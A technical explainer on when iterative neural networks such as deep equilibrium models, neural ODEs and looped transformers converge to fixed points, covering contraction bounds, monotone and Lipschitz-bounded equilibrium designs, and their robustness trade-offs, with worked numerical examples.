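# Convergence and fixed points in iterative neural networks as a source of predictability guarantees

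## Networks that compute by repetition, and what could be guaranteed about them

An iterative neural network applies one learned step repeatedly to an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and then reads its answer off the final state. An ordinary deep network instead sends its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. Because an iterative network can keep repeating its step, we also need to know what happens to its state in the long run. The state may settle at a fixed value, cycle through the same few values, grow without limit, or wander without repeating.

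The case where the network's state comes to rest is the most interesting for guarantees. Engineers mostly find out what a trained network does with an input by running it. But mathematicians have long studied repeated steps, and for some kinds of step they can prove in advance that the state will settle, how fast it will settle, and how far the resting point moves when the input changes. It is less clear whether those proofs cover the networks people train or the problems users worry about.

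In symbols, the repeated step is

z(k+1) = f(z(k), x)

where x is the input, z(k) is the state after k repetitions, and f is the update map, the part that training shapes.

### A square root by repetition

Hero of Alexandria described a method for square roots in the first century that has exactly this form. To find the root of x, guess a number z, then replace it with the average of z and x/z:

f(z, x) = (z + x/z) / 2

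(This is Newton's method applied to the equation z² = x.) With x = 2 and a first guess of 1, the successive states are 1.5, 1.416667, 1.414216 and 1.414214, after which the first six decimals stop changing. The state has reached a fixed point, or equilibrium, which is a value z* that the step leaves unchanged, so z* = f(z*, x). The residual, the size of f(z, x) − z, measures how much the next step would change the state. Here it falls from 0.5 to 0.083, 0.0025 and then 0.000002.

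The step has two fixed points, √2 and −√2. Both are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. Each has a basin, which Knill, in *Complex Dynamics*, defines for Newton's method as all the starting points from which the iteration converges to that root. The positive numbers are the basin of √2 and the negative numbers are the basin of −√2, so a first guess of −1 leads to −1.414. If the user wanted the positive root, −√2 is a spurious fixed point, because the residual there is zero but the answer is wrong.

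Two complications will matter for networks. First, some fixed points repel. The step z → 2z leaves 0 unchanged, but repeating it from any other number moves the state further from 0. A method that searches directly for a zero residual would still find 0. Second, a small residual doesn't prove that a fixed point is near. If the step z → z + 1/z is repeated starting from 1, the residual shrinks towards zero while the state grows without bound. A program set to stop at a residual of 0.001 would stop after roughly half a million steps and report success, although this step has no fixed point.

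The square-root step also uses its input, 2, in every repetition. This is called input injection, or recall. The alternative is to use the input only as the starting state. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) compare two one-line systems. The result of z → z + 1 depends on the starting state and on how long the system runs, while z → (z + 1)/2 converges to 1 from any start. They call the second system path independent because its long-run behaviour is the same whatever the starting state. That system has no place for an input, but replacing the 1 with an input x makes it converge to x from any start. Anil and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to networks. If a path-independent network has no input injection, its long-run behaviour can't depend on its input.

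### Three families of network

Deep equilibrium models use the fixed point most directly. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that when the layers of a deep sequence model all share the same weights, each extra layer tends to change the state less, and the state approaches a fixed point. They therefore replaced the stack of layers with a model whose output is that fixed point.

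A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) repeats a single layer or block, and the input enters every evaluation of it. The state starts at zero, and a numerical method called a solver then looks for the fixed point. The solver can be plain iteration or Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states into a better next guess. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which approximates Newton's method with less computation. Their solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or after a maximum number of iterations. If it reaches the maximum first, it still returns a state, and the rest of the network still turns that state into an answer. Only checking the residual shows whether the answer came from anything close to a fixed point.

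DEQs train by implicit differentiation. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*, x) and solving gives the change in z* that a small change in a weight or in the input produces. This change equals (I − J)⁻¹ times the direct change in f, where I is the identity matrix and J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state, taken at z*. The formula uses only the final state, so training memory does not grow with the number of solver steps.

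None of this forces a fixed point to exist. Bai and colleagues say that f generally has to be "stable and constrained" for the solver to work reliably, and they chose layers whose outputs stay within limits. Anil and colleagues are blunter. An unrestricted equilibrium model can easily express a step that diverges everywhere, and they find it interesting that trained ones so often settle anyway. (Monotone equilibrium networks, a later variant, restrict the weights so that exactly one fixed point exists.)

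Neural ODEs start from the residual network, a common kind of deep network in which each layer adds a correction to the state: z(k+1) = z(k) + g(z(k)). *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) considers the limit as the layers multiply and the corrections shrink. In that limit the state changes continuously, following the differential equation dz/dt = g(z, t), where g is a neural network. A solver evaluates g repeatedly, at as many moments as it needs, up to a preset time T. The output is the state at T, whether or not it has settled. The input sets the starting state z(0) and, in the basic design, is not used again.

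A neural ODE's solver also has a tolerance, but it controls how far the computed path may stray from the equation's exact solution. Chen and colleagues showed that loosening this tolerance makes the computation faster but less accurate. The solver can meet its tolerance while the state at time T is still changing quickly, so "the solver converged" does not mean that the state has settled. In a DEQ, it means that another update would barely change the state.

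A neural ODE takes its input as the starting state, which also limits the kind of stability it could use. If every starting state converged to the same fixed point, the network would, given enough time, produce the same output for a cat and a lorry. A useful neural ODE needs a weaker property, such as several attractors with separate basins, or paths that start close together and stay close until the final time T.

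Looped transformers are the newest of the three in wide use and the least tidy. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates these vectors layer by layer. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines a looped transformer as one that gets part or all of its depth by applying shared layers repeatedly. One example is Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters built and trained in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, a block of four layers repeats, and two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token. With 32 loops, these eight layers give the network a depth of 132 layers.

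Huginn's state starts as random noise, and the output of the opening layers enters the block at every loop. Geiping and colleagues justify this repeated input by comparison with gradient descent, which finds a function's low point by repeatedly stepping downhill. When the function depends on some data, every step needs that data, because an outcome computed with the data supplied only at the start would depend only on the starting point. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) classes Ouro, the looped language model of *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), among the designs that use the input only at the first step.

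Stopping rules vary just as much. The simplest is a loop count that the user sets. Huginn's developers also tried stopping once two successive loops gave nearly the same prediction. Ouro learns to assign each loop a probability of stopping there, and its answer comes from the first loop at which the running total of these probabilities passes a threshold. However, Le and colleagues report that Ouro's released code runs all the loops regardless and uses the threshold only to select which loop's output to return.

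A looped transformer need not reach a fixed point, and most are not built to, though *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many of them converge to a constant cyclic trajectory. The distinction between looped transformers and DEQs is also becoming less clear. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad give a looped transformer a DEQ's stopping rule. An ordinary transformer proposes an answer, then a smaller looped module runs on it, with the proposal injected at each step, until the residual is small relative to the state or the solver reaches its iteration limit.

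### Attacks and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The size of the alteration must stay below a stated limit. The textbook case is a photograph whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice.

The usual way to search for an adversarial input is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker repeatedly makes the small change to the input that would raise the network's error fastest, and if the total change exceeds a size limit, brings it back within the limit. Adversarial training defends against this attack by generating such inputs during training and teaching the network to get them right.

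PGD is only as good as its gradients, the derivatives an attacker uses to choose how to change the input. Gradient obfuscation occurs when misleading gradients make a network appear robust even though harmful inputs exist within the limit. A different kind of attack can still find those inputs. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found this problem in DEQs. It arises naturally there because the implicit formula uses only the final state and ignores the solver's intermediate states.

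An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from a network's training data, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. For instance, Anil and colleagues trained networks on mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested them on mazes of 25 by 25.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A guarantee from convergence could mean any of four things: that the computation settles, that the settled output varies little with the input, that failure to settle marks an unusual input, or that the settled output is correct or safe to act on. Some of these can hold without the others, as computing a square root by iteration shows.

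An iteration settles if, for every input in a stated range, it reaches a fixed point or gets within a tolerance of one in a known number of steps. This has been proved for computing the square root of a positive number from a positive first guess, and for repeating any contraction, a step that multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor smaller than 1.

Low sensitivity means that any two inputs x and x′ satisfy ‖z*(x′) − z*(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖, where the bars denote size and L, a Lipschitz constant, is small enough to be useful. Settling does not guarantee low sensitivity. The square-root iteration settles at both x = 2 and x = 0.0001, but by the implicit formula √x changes at a rate of 1/(2√x), which is about 0.35 at the first point and 50 at the second.

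An attractor need not protect a DEQ against small changes to its input. Yang and colleagues describe the expectation that it would, since a fixed point is a local attractor, but note that experiments had shown ordinary DEQs were vulnerable to adversarial attacks. These attacks change the input x, which can move the attractor itself. For example, an iteration that computes √2 will return to that value if its state is disturbed, but if the 2 is changed to a 3, it will converge just as firmly on 1.732.

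The case x = −1, which has no real square root, illustrates the warning claim. From a first guess of 2, the states run 0.75, −0.29, 1.57, 0.47, −0.84 and never settle. Skowronek and Gora (2007), in *Chaos in Newtonian iterations*, proved that the iteration is chaotic in this case. Anyone watching the residual would know that something was wrong. But someone who types 6 instead of 9 by mistake gets 2.449, and the residual falls to zero as usual. False alarms are also possible. The number of iterations a DEQ needs depends partly on how difficult the input is, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) points out, so slow convergence may only mean that the problem is hard. The residual can even be larger on familiar kinds of input than on unfamiliar ones. One of the maze networks of Anil and colleagues left a residual of 11.83 on mazes of the size it had trained on and 0.016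 on much larger ones, with accuracy above 99.8% on both.

The warning claim also conflicts with the settling claim. If a network is guaranteed to settle on every input, failure to settle can no longer serve as a warning. At best, differences in how quickly it settles on different inputs provide a weaker one.

Still, settling, low sensitivity and warning are all reasonable candidates for a guarantee. Each concerns how repetitions of the step f behave, and one can hope to prove or measure it without knowing the right answer to any particular question. Correctness also depends on the task. The square-root method is correct because somebody chose the step so that its fixed points solve z² = x, and anyone can check the result by squaring it. A trained step has no such equation. Training pushes its fixed points towards the right answers on the training examples, but elsewhere a fixed point is only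 where the state stopped. Le and colleagues make the same point about stopping rules for looped transformers, where neither confidence nor stability guarantees that a prediction is correct. Showing that a settled output is correct requires something that refers to the task itself, such as an independent check of the answer. One can easily check a maze solution by following the proposed path to see whether it runs into a wall, but most of what people ask language models has no check that easy.

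## What contraction proves and what local stability leaves open

In 1922 Stefan Banach published the theorem behind most proofs that a repeated step settles. It concerns contractions. For a given input x, the step f is a contraction with factor κ if κ is below 1 and

‖f(z, x) − f(z′, x)‖ ≤ κ‖z − z′‖

for every pair of states z and z′. The theorem also requires that f never leads out of the set of permitted states, and that this set contains the limits of its own sequences. (Both conditions hold automatically if any list of n real numbers can be a state.) Then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeating f leads to it from every starting state.

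The proof is short. Each move is at most κ times as long as the move before it. If the first move has length d, all the moves after step k add up to at most

κᵏd(1 + κ + κ² + …) = κᵏd / (1 − κ)

which shrinks to zero as k grows. The states must therefore close in on a limit, and because f is continuous, that limit is a fixed point. A second fixed point is impossible, since the step would leave the distance between the two unchanged and a contraction has to shrink it.

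Moving every pair of states closer together does not guarantee convergence. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the step z → z + 1/z brings every pair closer but never settles. The distance between two numbers shrinks by a smaller fraction as the numbers grow, so no single κ below 1 works for every pair.

### Three bounds

Each step multiplies the distance to z* by at most κ, so after k steps the distance is at most κᵏ times its initial value. Seven steps are enough to reduce it by a factor of 100 when κ = 0.5, but the same reduction can take 459 steps when κ = 0.99.

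The residual also bounds the error. Imagine travelling from a state z to z* by way of f(z, x). The length of the first leg is the residual r. The second leg runs from f(z, x) to z*, which equals f(z*, x), so its length is at most κ‖z − z*‖. Together they give ‖z − z*‖ ≤ r + κ‖z − z*‖, which rearranges to

‖z − z*‖ ≤ r / (1 − κ)

This holds for any state, whichever solver produced it.

The same inequality limits the effect of a change in the input. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f in x, so that replacing x with x′ changes the result of one step by at most L‖x′ − x‖. Under the new input, the old fixed point z*(x) then has a residual of at most L‖x′ − x‖, and so

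‖z*(x′) − z*(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ / (1 − κ)

### Two steps that look alike

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1. In the step z → tanh(0.5z + x), a change in z therefore shrinks to half its size or less, so κ = 0.5, and a change in x does not grow, so L = 1. For each input, the iteration converges to the same fixed point from any starting state. Changing the input moves that fixed point by at most twice as much. A state with a residual of 0.01 is within 0.02 of the fixed point.

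With x = 1 and a start at 0, the states run 0.762, 0.881, 0.894 and 0.895. At 0.881 the residual is 0.0127, so the error is at most 0.025, and its actual value is 0.014. The sensitivity bound of 2 is much looser here, because near x = 1 the answer moves by only 0.22 times the change in input, although near x = 0 it moves by the full factor of 2.

Replacing 0.5 with 2 gives the step z → tanh(2z + x), whose slope can reach 2, so it is not a contraction. At x = 0 it has three fixed points, near −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The outer two attract and the middle one repels.

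Starting from z = 0 with an input of 0.001, this step produces the states 0.001, 0.003, 0.007 and 0.015, roughly doubling each time, and then levels off at 0.96. With an input of −0.001, it levels off at −0.96. The residual goes to zero in both cases. Changing the input by 0.002 therefore moves the final state by 1.92, almost a thousand times as far, and this ratio grows without bound as the two inputs approach zero. A network that answers yes or no based on the sign of z would give opposite answers for the two inputs.

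### Stability near one fixed point

For an unrestricted trained network, κ is usually unknown and may not exist. It is easier to examine the fixed point z* that the network has reached. The step acts on small displacements from z* almost exactly as the Jacobian J does. If the spectral radius of J (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, all states close enough to z* converge to it. Labovich (2026) uses this condition in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* to decide when a looped network's fixed point attracts.

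The implicit formula that DEQs use in training also gives the sensitivity of the fixed point to the input:

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

When the spectral radius is below 1, (I − J)⁻¹ equals I + J + J² + …, so the formula adds the input's direct effect on one step to the effects carried through later steps. If J shrinks every displacement to at most κ times its length, the norm of the sum is at most 1/(1 − κ), as in Banach's setting. Labovich also proved that if a network with input injection starts from a fixed initial state and converges to a fixed point where the spectral radius is below 1, the sensitivity of its state after T loops approaches the formula's value as T grows. The formula therefore applies approximately to a long run of the actual program, as well as to the fixed point itself.

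At x = 0, tanh(2z + x) does very well on these local tests. Both outer fixed points have a spectral radius of 0.17 and a sensitivity of 0.10, a twentieth of the worst case for the step that contracts. These values correctly describe how far each fixed point moves, but the jump from −0.96 to 0.96 happens because the state ends up at a different fixed point. For a small input x, the boundary between the two basins lies at about −x. The starting state 0 is just above that boundary when x is 0.001 and just below it when x is −0.001.

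No calculation at z* alone can determine where the boundary of its basin lies or how many other fixed points exist. Labovich acknowledges that the stability conditions do not describe the size of the basin and so do not ensure that a given starting point reaches the fixed point.

Even a spectral radius well below 1 leaves room for displacements to grow before they decay. Take a state made of two numbers, a and b, and the step

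a → 0.5a + 10b, b → 0.5b + x

Its spectral radius is 0.5. But if b moves 1 away from its resting value, a is off by 10 after one step and again after two, and stays off by more than 1 until the eighth. In a nonlinear network, a surge like this can carry the state out of the basin. The fixed point is also more sensitive to the input than it was in the one-number step tanh(0.5z + x), which had the same spectral radius but a sensitivity of 2. Here b = 2x and a = 40x at the fixed point, so a changes by 40 times the change in input.

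This two-number step is a contraction, with κ about 0.55, if we weight differences in b a hundred times as heavily as differences in a. Banach's theorem allows any such choice of distance. But the three bounds then apply to the weighted distance, and converting them to ordinary distance can loosen them by a factor of up to 100. A user therefore needs to know which distance a contraction factor refers to in order to interpret it.

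Sensitivity can also grow without limit as the spectral radius approaches 1, because I − J comes close to having no inverse. The upper fixed point of tanh(2z + x) behaves this way as x falls below zero:

| Input x | Upper fixed point | Spectral radius | Sensitivity to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.958 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.802 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| −0.53 | 0.738 | 0.91 | 5.2 |
| −0.5328 | 0.711 | 0.99 | 47 |

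Just beyond the input in the last row, the upper fixed point disappears, and a state that had been there falls to about −0.99. A spectral radius of 0.17 at one input therefore does not guarantee that the fixed point still exists at another.

### A residual without a contraction factor

The bound r/(1 − κ) doesn't limit the error if κ is unknown, because the same residual r can occur with very different errors. The step z → z + 0.0001(a − z), which moves the state one ten-thousandth of the way towards a number a, is a contraction with κ = 0.9999. Under this step, a state 100 away from a has a residual of 0.01, whereas for tanh(0.5z + x) the same residual meant an error of at most 0.02.

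Stopping early can also give a different answer from continuing to iterate. Suppose a program repeats tanh(2z + x) with x = 0.001 and stops once the residual is below 0.01. At the starting state z = 0, the residual is already 0.001, so the program stops and returns 0, which is close to the repelling fixed point. If it had continued, the residual would have risen before it fell, and the answer would have been 0.96.

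Dividing each residual by the one before measures how much the residual shrinks at each step along the path the state took. As the state approaches 0.96, this ratio falls to about 0.17. Banach's theorem needs a κ that holds for every pair of states, so the ratios from one run can't establish it.

### The price in expressive power

The usual reason given for not always requiring contraction is that it limits what a network can compute. Labovich bluntly calls a contraction "useless as an algorithm" because its output is the same whatever the input, but that is true only without input injection. With input injection, each input has its own contraction and fixed point. For example, the step tanh(0.5z + x) contracts for every x, and iterating it converges to 0 when x = 0 and to 0.895 when x = 1.

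A better objection is that contraction limits which functions the network can compute. If one κ and one L hold for all inputs, the network's function can be no steeper than L/(1 − κ). This bound makes the network predictable, but it also prevents the network from matching correct answers that change more sharply with the input than the bound allows.

There is some evidence that training pushes the contraction factor towards its cap. *Countercurrent Multiplier Networks* (2026) describes an iterative step modelled on the kidney. In a version built to contract, the measured contraction factor rose from 0.882 before training to 0.982 afterwards, so the multiplier 1/(1 − κ) grew from about 8.5 to 56. The guarantee still held, but a residual that had placed the state within 0.01 of the answer now placed it only within about 0.07.

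Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, asked what becomes possible if the contraction factor may vary with the input. Their opening example is the function 1/x for inputs between 0 and 1, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. They compute it by repeating

f(z, x) = z − η(xz − 1)

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηx, so the step contracts for every permitted x. Nothing in the step itself is steep, and it never divides by x.

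The contraction guarantee weakens as x approaches zero. With η = 0.5 and x = 1, the contraction factor κ is 0.5, and seven steps reduce the error by a factor of 100. At x = 0.01, κ is 0.995, and the same reduction takes 919 steps. At this value of x, a residual of 0.01 means an error of 2, and the answer changes 10,000 times as fast as the input.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a general theorem about steps that they call regular. A regular step has to meet two conditions:

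- For each state z, f is Lipschitz in x over the whole set of inputs, with a constant that grows at most linearly with the size of z.
- For each input x, f is a contraction over the entire state space, with a factor κ(x) strictly between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with x.

They proved that the fixed points of regular steps can represent every locally Lipschitz function and no others. A function is locally Lipschitz if each permitted input has a neighbourhood where the slope stays below a finite limit. That limit may differ from place to place and may grow without bound near an excluded input, as it does for 1/x near 0. Their definition assumes a bounded set of inputs, and their appendix extends both halves of the proof to unbounded sets.

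The class includes the jump produced by iterating tanh(2z + x) from z = 0, where the answer is near 0.96 for small positive x and near −0.96 for small negative x. The map from x to the answer is locally Lipschitz if the input 0 is excluded, so some regular step has exactly these answers as its fixed points. That step has one fixed point per input and converges from every start, yet inputs of 0.001 and −0.001 still lead to opposite answers. Contraction at each input therefore guarantees that the computation settles, but it puts no useful limit on sensitivity unless κ(x) also stays a known distance below 1.

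To prove that every locally Lipschitz function F is within reach, Liu and colleagues use the step

f(z, x) = (1 − ε(x))z + ε(x)F(x)

which moves the state a fraction ε(x) of the way towards the right answer. They choose ε(x) to be small wherever F is steep, so that the product ε(x)F(x) stays gentle. (For 1/x, the choice ε(x) = ηx gives back the step in their example.) This construction already contains F, the function that the network was supposed to learn. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable step exists, but not that a layer of reasonable size can represent it or that training will find it. Nor does it promise one number of steps that is enough for all inputs.

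Their experiments show trained networks becoming more sensitive to input changes as they iterate. For two networks that sharpen blurred photographs, they compared the outputs for 200 test images with the outputs for slightly altered versions. After one step, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.14 in one network and 0.44 in the other. With more steps, it rose and levelled off at around 5 in both, while the pictures improved. In a network that predicts a steady fluid flow from the forces acting on it, the largest ratio rose from 23 to about 367 over 50 steps, while the average error fell to about 8%. The worst cases could be higher, since these ratios cover only the alterations they tried.

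Liu and colleagues argue that this sensitivity comes from the problem itself, so any accurate model would have to share it. That is persuasive for fluid flow, where the true solution can respond sharply to a change in the forces, but less so for a photo classifier, because a change too small for a person to see should rarely alter the right label. For such a classifier, a cap on steepness may rule out more mistakes than correct answers.

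The same experiments provide little evidence about how much performance is lost by guaranteeing convergence, because Liu and colleagues did not force any of these networks to contract. They do support the value of iteration. The fluid network, with 2.4 million weights, had an average error of 7.9%, against 13.6% for a conventional network with 29 million. In deblurring, one iterative network beat a conventional stack sixteen times as deep, and the other narrowly lost to a stack with the same depth advantage.

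The benefit of iteration also depends on the data. *Separation and Bias of Deep Equilibrium Models on Expressivity and Learning Dynamics* proves that DEQs of moderate size can approximate certain steep functions that conventional networks of bounded depth can approximate only with exponentially large weights or even greater width. But *Deep Equilibrium Models are Almost Equivalent to Not-so-deep Explicit Models* (2024) finds almost no difference between a DEQ and a fairly shallow conventional network when the data come from a high-dimensional mixture of Gaussians.

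Monotone equilibrium networks and several related designs impose one bound on all inputs. Liu and colleagues advise against this and prefer to build knowledge of the particular problem into the step. Their approach may well produce more accurate networks, but the user then has no known κ, and so none of the three bounds. They say that guaranteeing regularity without losing expressive power remains an open problem.

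*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) offers a partial solution. In its design, the weights that act on the state depend on the input, so the network can respond more steeply to some inputs than to others. The network still contracts by construction, provided its weights meet a stability condition with the same margin for every input. That shared margin also limits how steep the network can be on any bounded set of inputs, so it could not follow 1/x as x approaches zero.

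## Equilibrium networks built so that they must converge

A network can have exactly one fixed point for every input even if its step is not a contraction. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, used this fact to design DEQs whose fixed point always exists and whose solver always finds it. They start from a simple layer:

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

Training adjusts the matrices W and U and the vector b. The activation function σ acts on each number separately. It must never decrease, and its slope must never exceed 1. Both tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meet these requirements.

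Plain iteration of this layer is a contraction if W shortens every vector by at least a fixed factor. Winston and Kolter need less than that. They limit only how far W pushes a vector v forward along its own direction:

v·Wv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖² for every v

where m is a positive number chosen in advance. W may still turn v sideways or send it backwards, however strongly. An equivalent condition is that the symmetric part of I − W, the average of that matrix and its transpose, has no eigenvalue below m. Mathematicians call such an operator strongly monotone.

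Layers often satisfy this condition before training, but training normally breaks it. Winston and Kolter therefore train two unrestricted matrices, A and B, and compute W from them:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

The last two terms cancel in v·Wv, and the −AᵀA term contributes −‖Av‖², which is never positive, so the condition holds for any A and B. Conversely, every W that satisfies the condition has this form. U and b need no restriction.

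### Why exactly one fixed point exists

*Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) gives a short argument that the fixed point is unique. Suppose z and z′ are both fixed points for the same input, and let d be their difference. Because σ never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, each coordinate of d has the same sign as the matching coordinate of Wd and is no larger in magnitude. Multiplying each coordinate of d by the matching coordinate of Wd and summing the products therefore gives ‖d‖² ≤ d·Wd. But the condition on W requires d·Wd to be at most (1 − m)‖d‖². Both inequalities can hold only if d is zero.

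By the same argument, changing the input by Δx moves the fixed point by at most ‖U‖‖Δx‖/m. Here m replaces the 1 − κ in the bound for a contraction.

To show that a fixed point exists, we can slow the step down. For ReLU, the slower version is

z → σ((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

with α between 0 and 1. It has the same fixed points as the original step. (Other activations need a small adjustment that depends on α.) The slower step multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²‖I − W‖², which is below 1 whenever α is below 2m/‖I − W‖². It is then a contraction, and Banach's theorem supplies the fixed point.

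### A 2×2 check

Let W have the rows (0, −3) and (3, 0). This matrix turns every vector through a right angle and triples its length. Since v·Wv is always zero, the condition holds with m = 1. In the formula for W, this corresponds to A = 0 and a matrix B whose only non-zero entry is −3 in the upper right corner. If Ux + b is (4, −2) and σ is ReLU, the step for a state (p, q) is

p → max(0, 4 − 3q), q → max(0, 3p − 2)

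The only fixed point is (1, 1). Plain iteration from (0, 0) never reaches it because it cycles forever through (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 10) and (0, 10), in that order.

Here ‖I − W‖² is 10, so the slower step converges for any α below 0.2. With the best choice, α = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to (1, 1) by at most 0.949, so 88 steps are enough to reduce it a hundredfold.

Winston and Kolter derive both this method and a faster one from operator splitting, a family of techniques for solving an equation whose two parts, here the linear map and the activation, are each easy to handle alone. The slower method is forward-backward splitting, which is plain iteration when α = 1. The faster method, Peaceman-Rachford splitting, solves a linear system with the matrix I + α(I − W) and then applies the activation. It also keeps a second vector from one step to the next, and it converges for every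 positive α. In the 2×2 example, the best α shrinks the error in that second vector by a factor of 0.72 per step, so 15 steps reduce it at least a hundredfold.

This speed requires solving the linear system at each iteration. For image networks, Winston and Kolter solve it with the fast Fourier transform, and each iteration then takes two to three times as long as an ordinary convolution.

### Results from trained monotone networks

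In practice, trained networks can leave the range where plain iteration works. On a network that Winston and Kolter trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, forward-backward splitting failed to converge for any α above 0.125. ‖I − W‖ also grew during training, so even Peaceman-Rachford splitting needed more and more iterations.

The guarantee also depends on the solver. Winston and Kolter trained ordinary DEQs of the same structure with Broyden's method, some with unrestricted weights and some with the monotone formula for W. All of them diverged within a few passes through the data, even when the solver was allowed 300 iterations. The monotone weights ensured that a fixed point existed, but Broyden's method was not guaranteed to find it.

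With about 170,000 parameters, the monotone networks reached 72% to 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while neural ODEs of the same size reached 55% to 59%. The monotone networks used an average of 20 solver iterations per batch during training, compared with 90 to 96 for the neural ODEs. A monotone network with about a million parameters, also trained on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, reached 89.0%. That was respectable for its size, but ResNet-18, a standard image network with ten million parameters, reaches 93.0%.

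These runs stopped once an iteration changed the state by less than 1% of its size, so the answers came from approximate fixed points.

### Other ways of measuring distance

Winston and Kolter's condition treats all coordinates of the state alike, which rules out some harmless networks. The two-number step discussed earlier, where a becomes 0.5a + 10b and b becomes 0.5b plus the input, always converges. But for v = (1, 1), v·Wv is 11, far above the limit of 2. Revay and colleagues let each coordinate have its own positive weight. Their condition is that some diagonal matrix Λ of such weights makes

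2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Equal weights give back Winston and Kolter's condition. For the two-number step, a weight of 1 on a and any weight above 100 on b will do. Training can adjust the weights along with everything else, since W again has a formula with unrestricted ingredients.

A second version of the formula includes a Lipschitz constant γ that the designer sets before training. Whatever the training data, the output never changes by more than γ times the change in the input. Knowing this limit in advance is more useful than knowing only that some finite bound exists. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with γ = 5 had an error rate of 1.81%, slightly lower than a monotone network's 2.04%. Lowering γ to 1 raised the error rate to 2.36%, and lowering it to 0.2 raised the rate to 7.41%.

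The bounds were also close to the true values. With γ = 1, an attack found a pair of inputs whose outputs differed by 0.865 times as much as the inputs did, so the true constant lies between 0.865 and 1. For an equilibrium network with no restrictions, the same kind of search found a ratio of 239, but this greater sensitivity did not make the network more accurate (its error was 2.08%). On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the trade-off was less favourable. A bound of 2 raised the error from 19.5% to 22.75%, and the largest ratio found was only 0.8.

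Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, instead measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate. This suits attacks that change every pixel slightly. In each row of W, they require the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries to be below 1. A large negative diagonal entry can therefore compensate for large entries elsewhere in its row. They guarantee this condition by building W from any matrix T, subtracting from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row and adding a constant below 1.

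The rotating matrix from the 2×2 check fails this test because each row gives 3, and it still fails however the coordinates are reweighted. Any W that passes the row test also satisfies the weighted condition of Revay and colleagues, by a standard result on matrices with dominant diagonals, so the row test allows no new networks. It does provide a bound in a different distance and a solver that needs little computation. The solver averages the old state with the result of a plain step, without solving a linear system. The diagonal of W directly gives the largest share the plain step may have.

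Jafarpour and colleagues compared three designs on MNIST, each with a state of 100 numbers:

| Design | Accuracy | Average solver iterations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step must contract | 97.21% | 10 |
| Monotone | 97.62% | 17 |
| Row test | 97.72% | 12 |

Requiring the plain step to contract lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on this easy task. On CIFAR-10, the row-test network took twice as many iterations as the monotone one, but each iteration took less computation, so a training pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 102.

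### SheafDEQ and a theorem with a gap

All these designs restrict W. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion*, try to get convergence from the activation function instead. Their network, SheafDEQ, works on graphs, where each node repeatedly updates its state using the states of its neighbours. The step is

H → tanh(P(H)) + β + B(X)

where H holds the states of all the nodes, B(X) is a non-negative contribution from the input, and β is a constant shift. P passes each neighbour's state through a matrix that the network computes afresh from the current states. It first normalises the states for this purpose, so that doubling H leaves the matrices unchanged and exactly doubles P(H).

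Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any shift β above 1 keeps every number in the state positive. Bourgerie and colleagues can then measure the distance between two states by the largest difference between the logarithms of their entries, which tracks proportional changes. They prove that if P is Lipschitz and β is at least 1.2, iteration converges to the same fixed point from any positive starting state. The guaranteed speed depends heavily on β. They quote a contraction factor of 0.99 for β = 1.2 and 0.499 for β = 1.603.

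These conditions are not sufficient, as a small case shows. Take two linked nodes that share the same state (p, q), let the matrices be constant, and set β = 1.2 and B(X) = 0. The theorem permits all of this, and it puts no limit on the size or sign of the weights. With weights of 10 and −10, the step is

p → tanh(10(p − q)) + 1.2, q → tanh(10(q − p)) + 1.2

Starting from (1.3, 1.2), the state moves to (1.96, 0.44) and then settles at (2.2, 0.2). Starting from (1.2, 1.3), which is also positive, it settles at a different fixed point, (0.2, 2.2). The conditions control the effect of scaling the whole state, but not the effect of changing p alone, which weights of opposite sign can magnify. The contraction holds if the weights are constant and never negative, but this excludes weights that can reverse a neighbour's message, which are one of the main reasons to use SheafDEQ.

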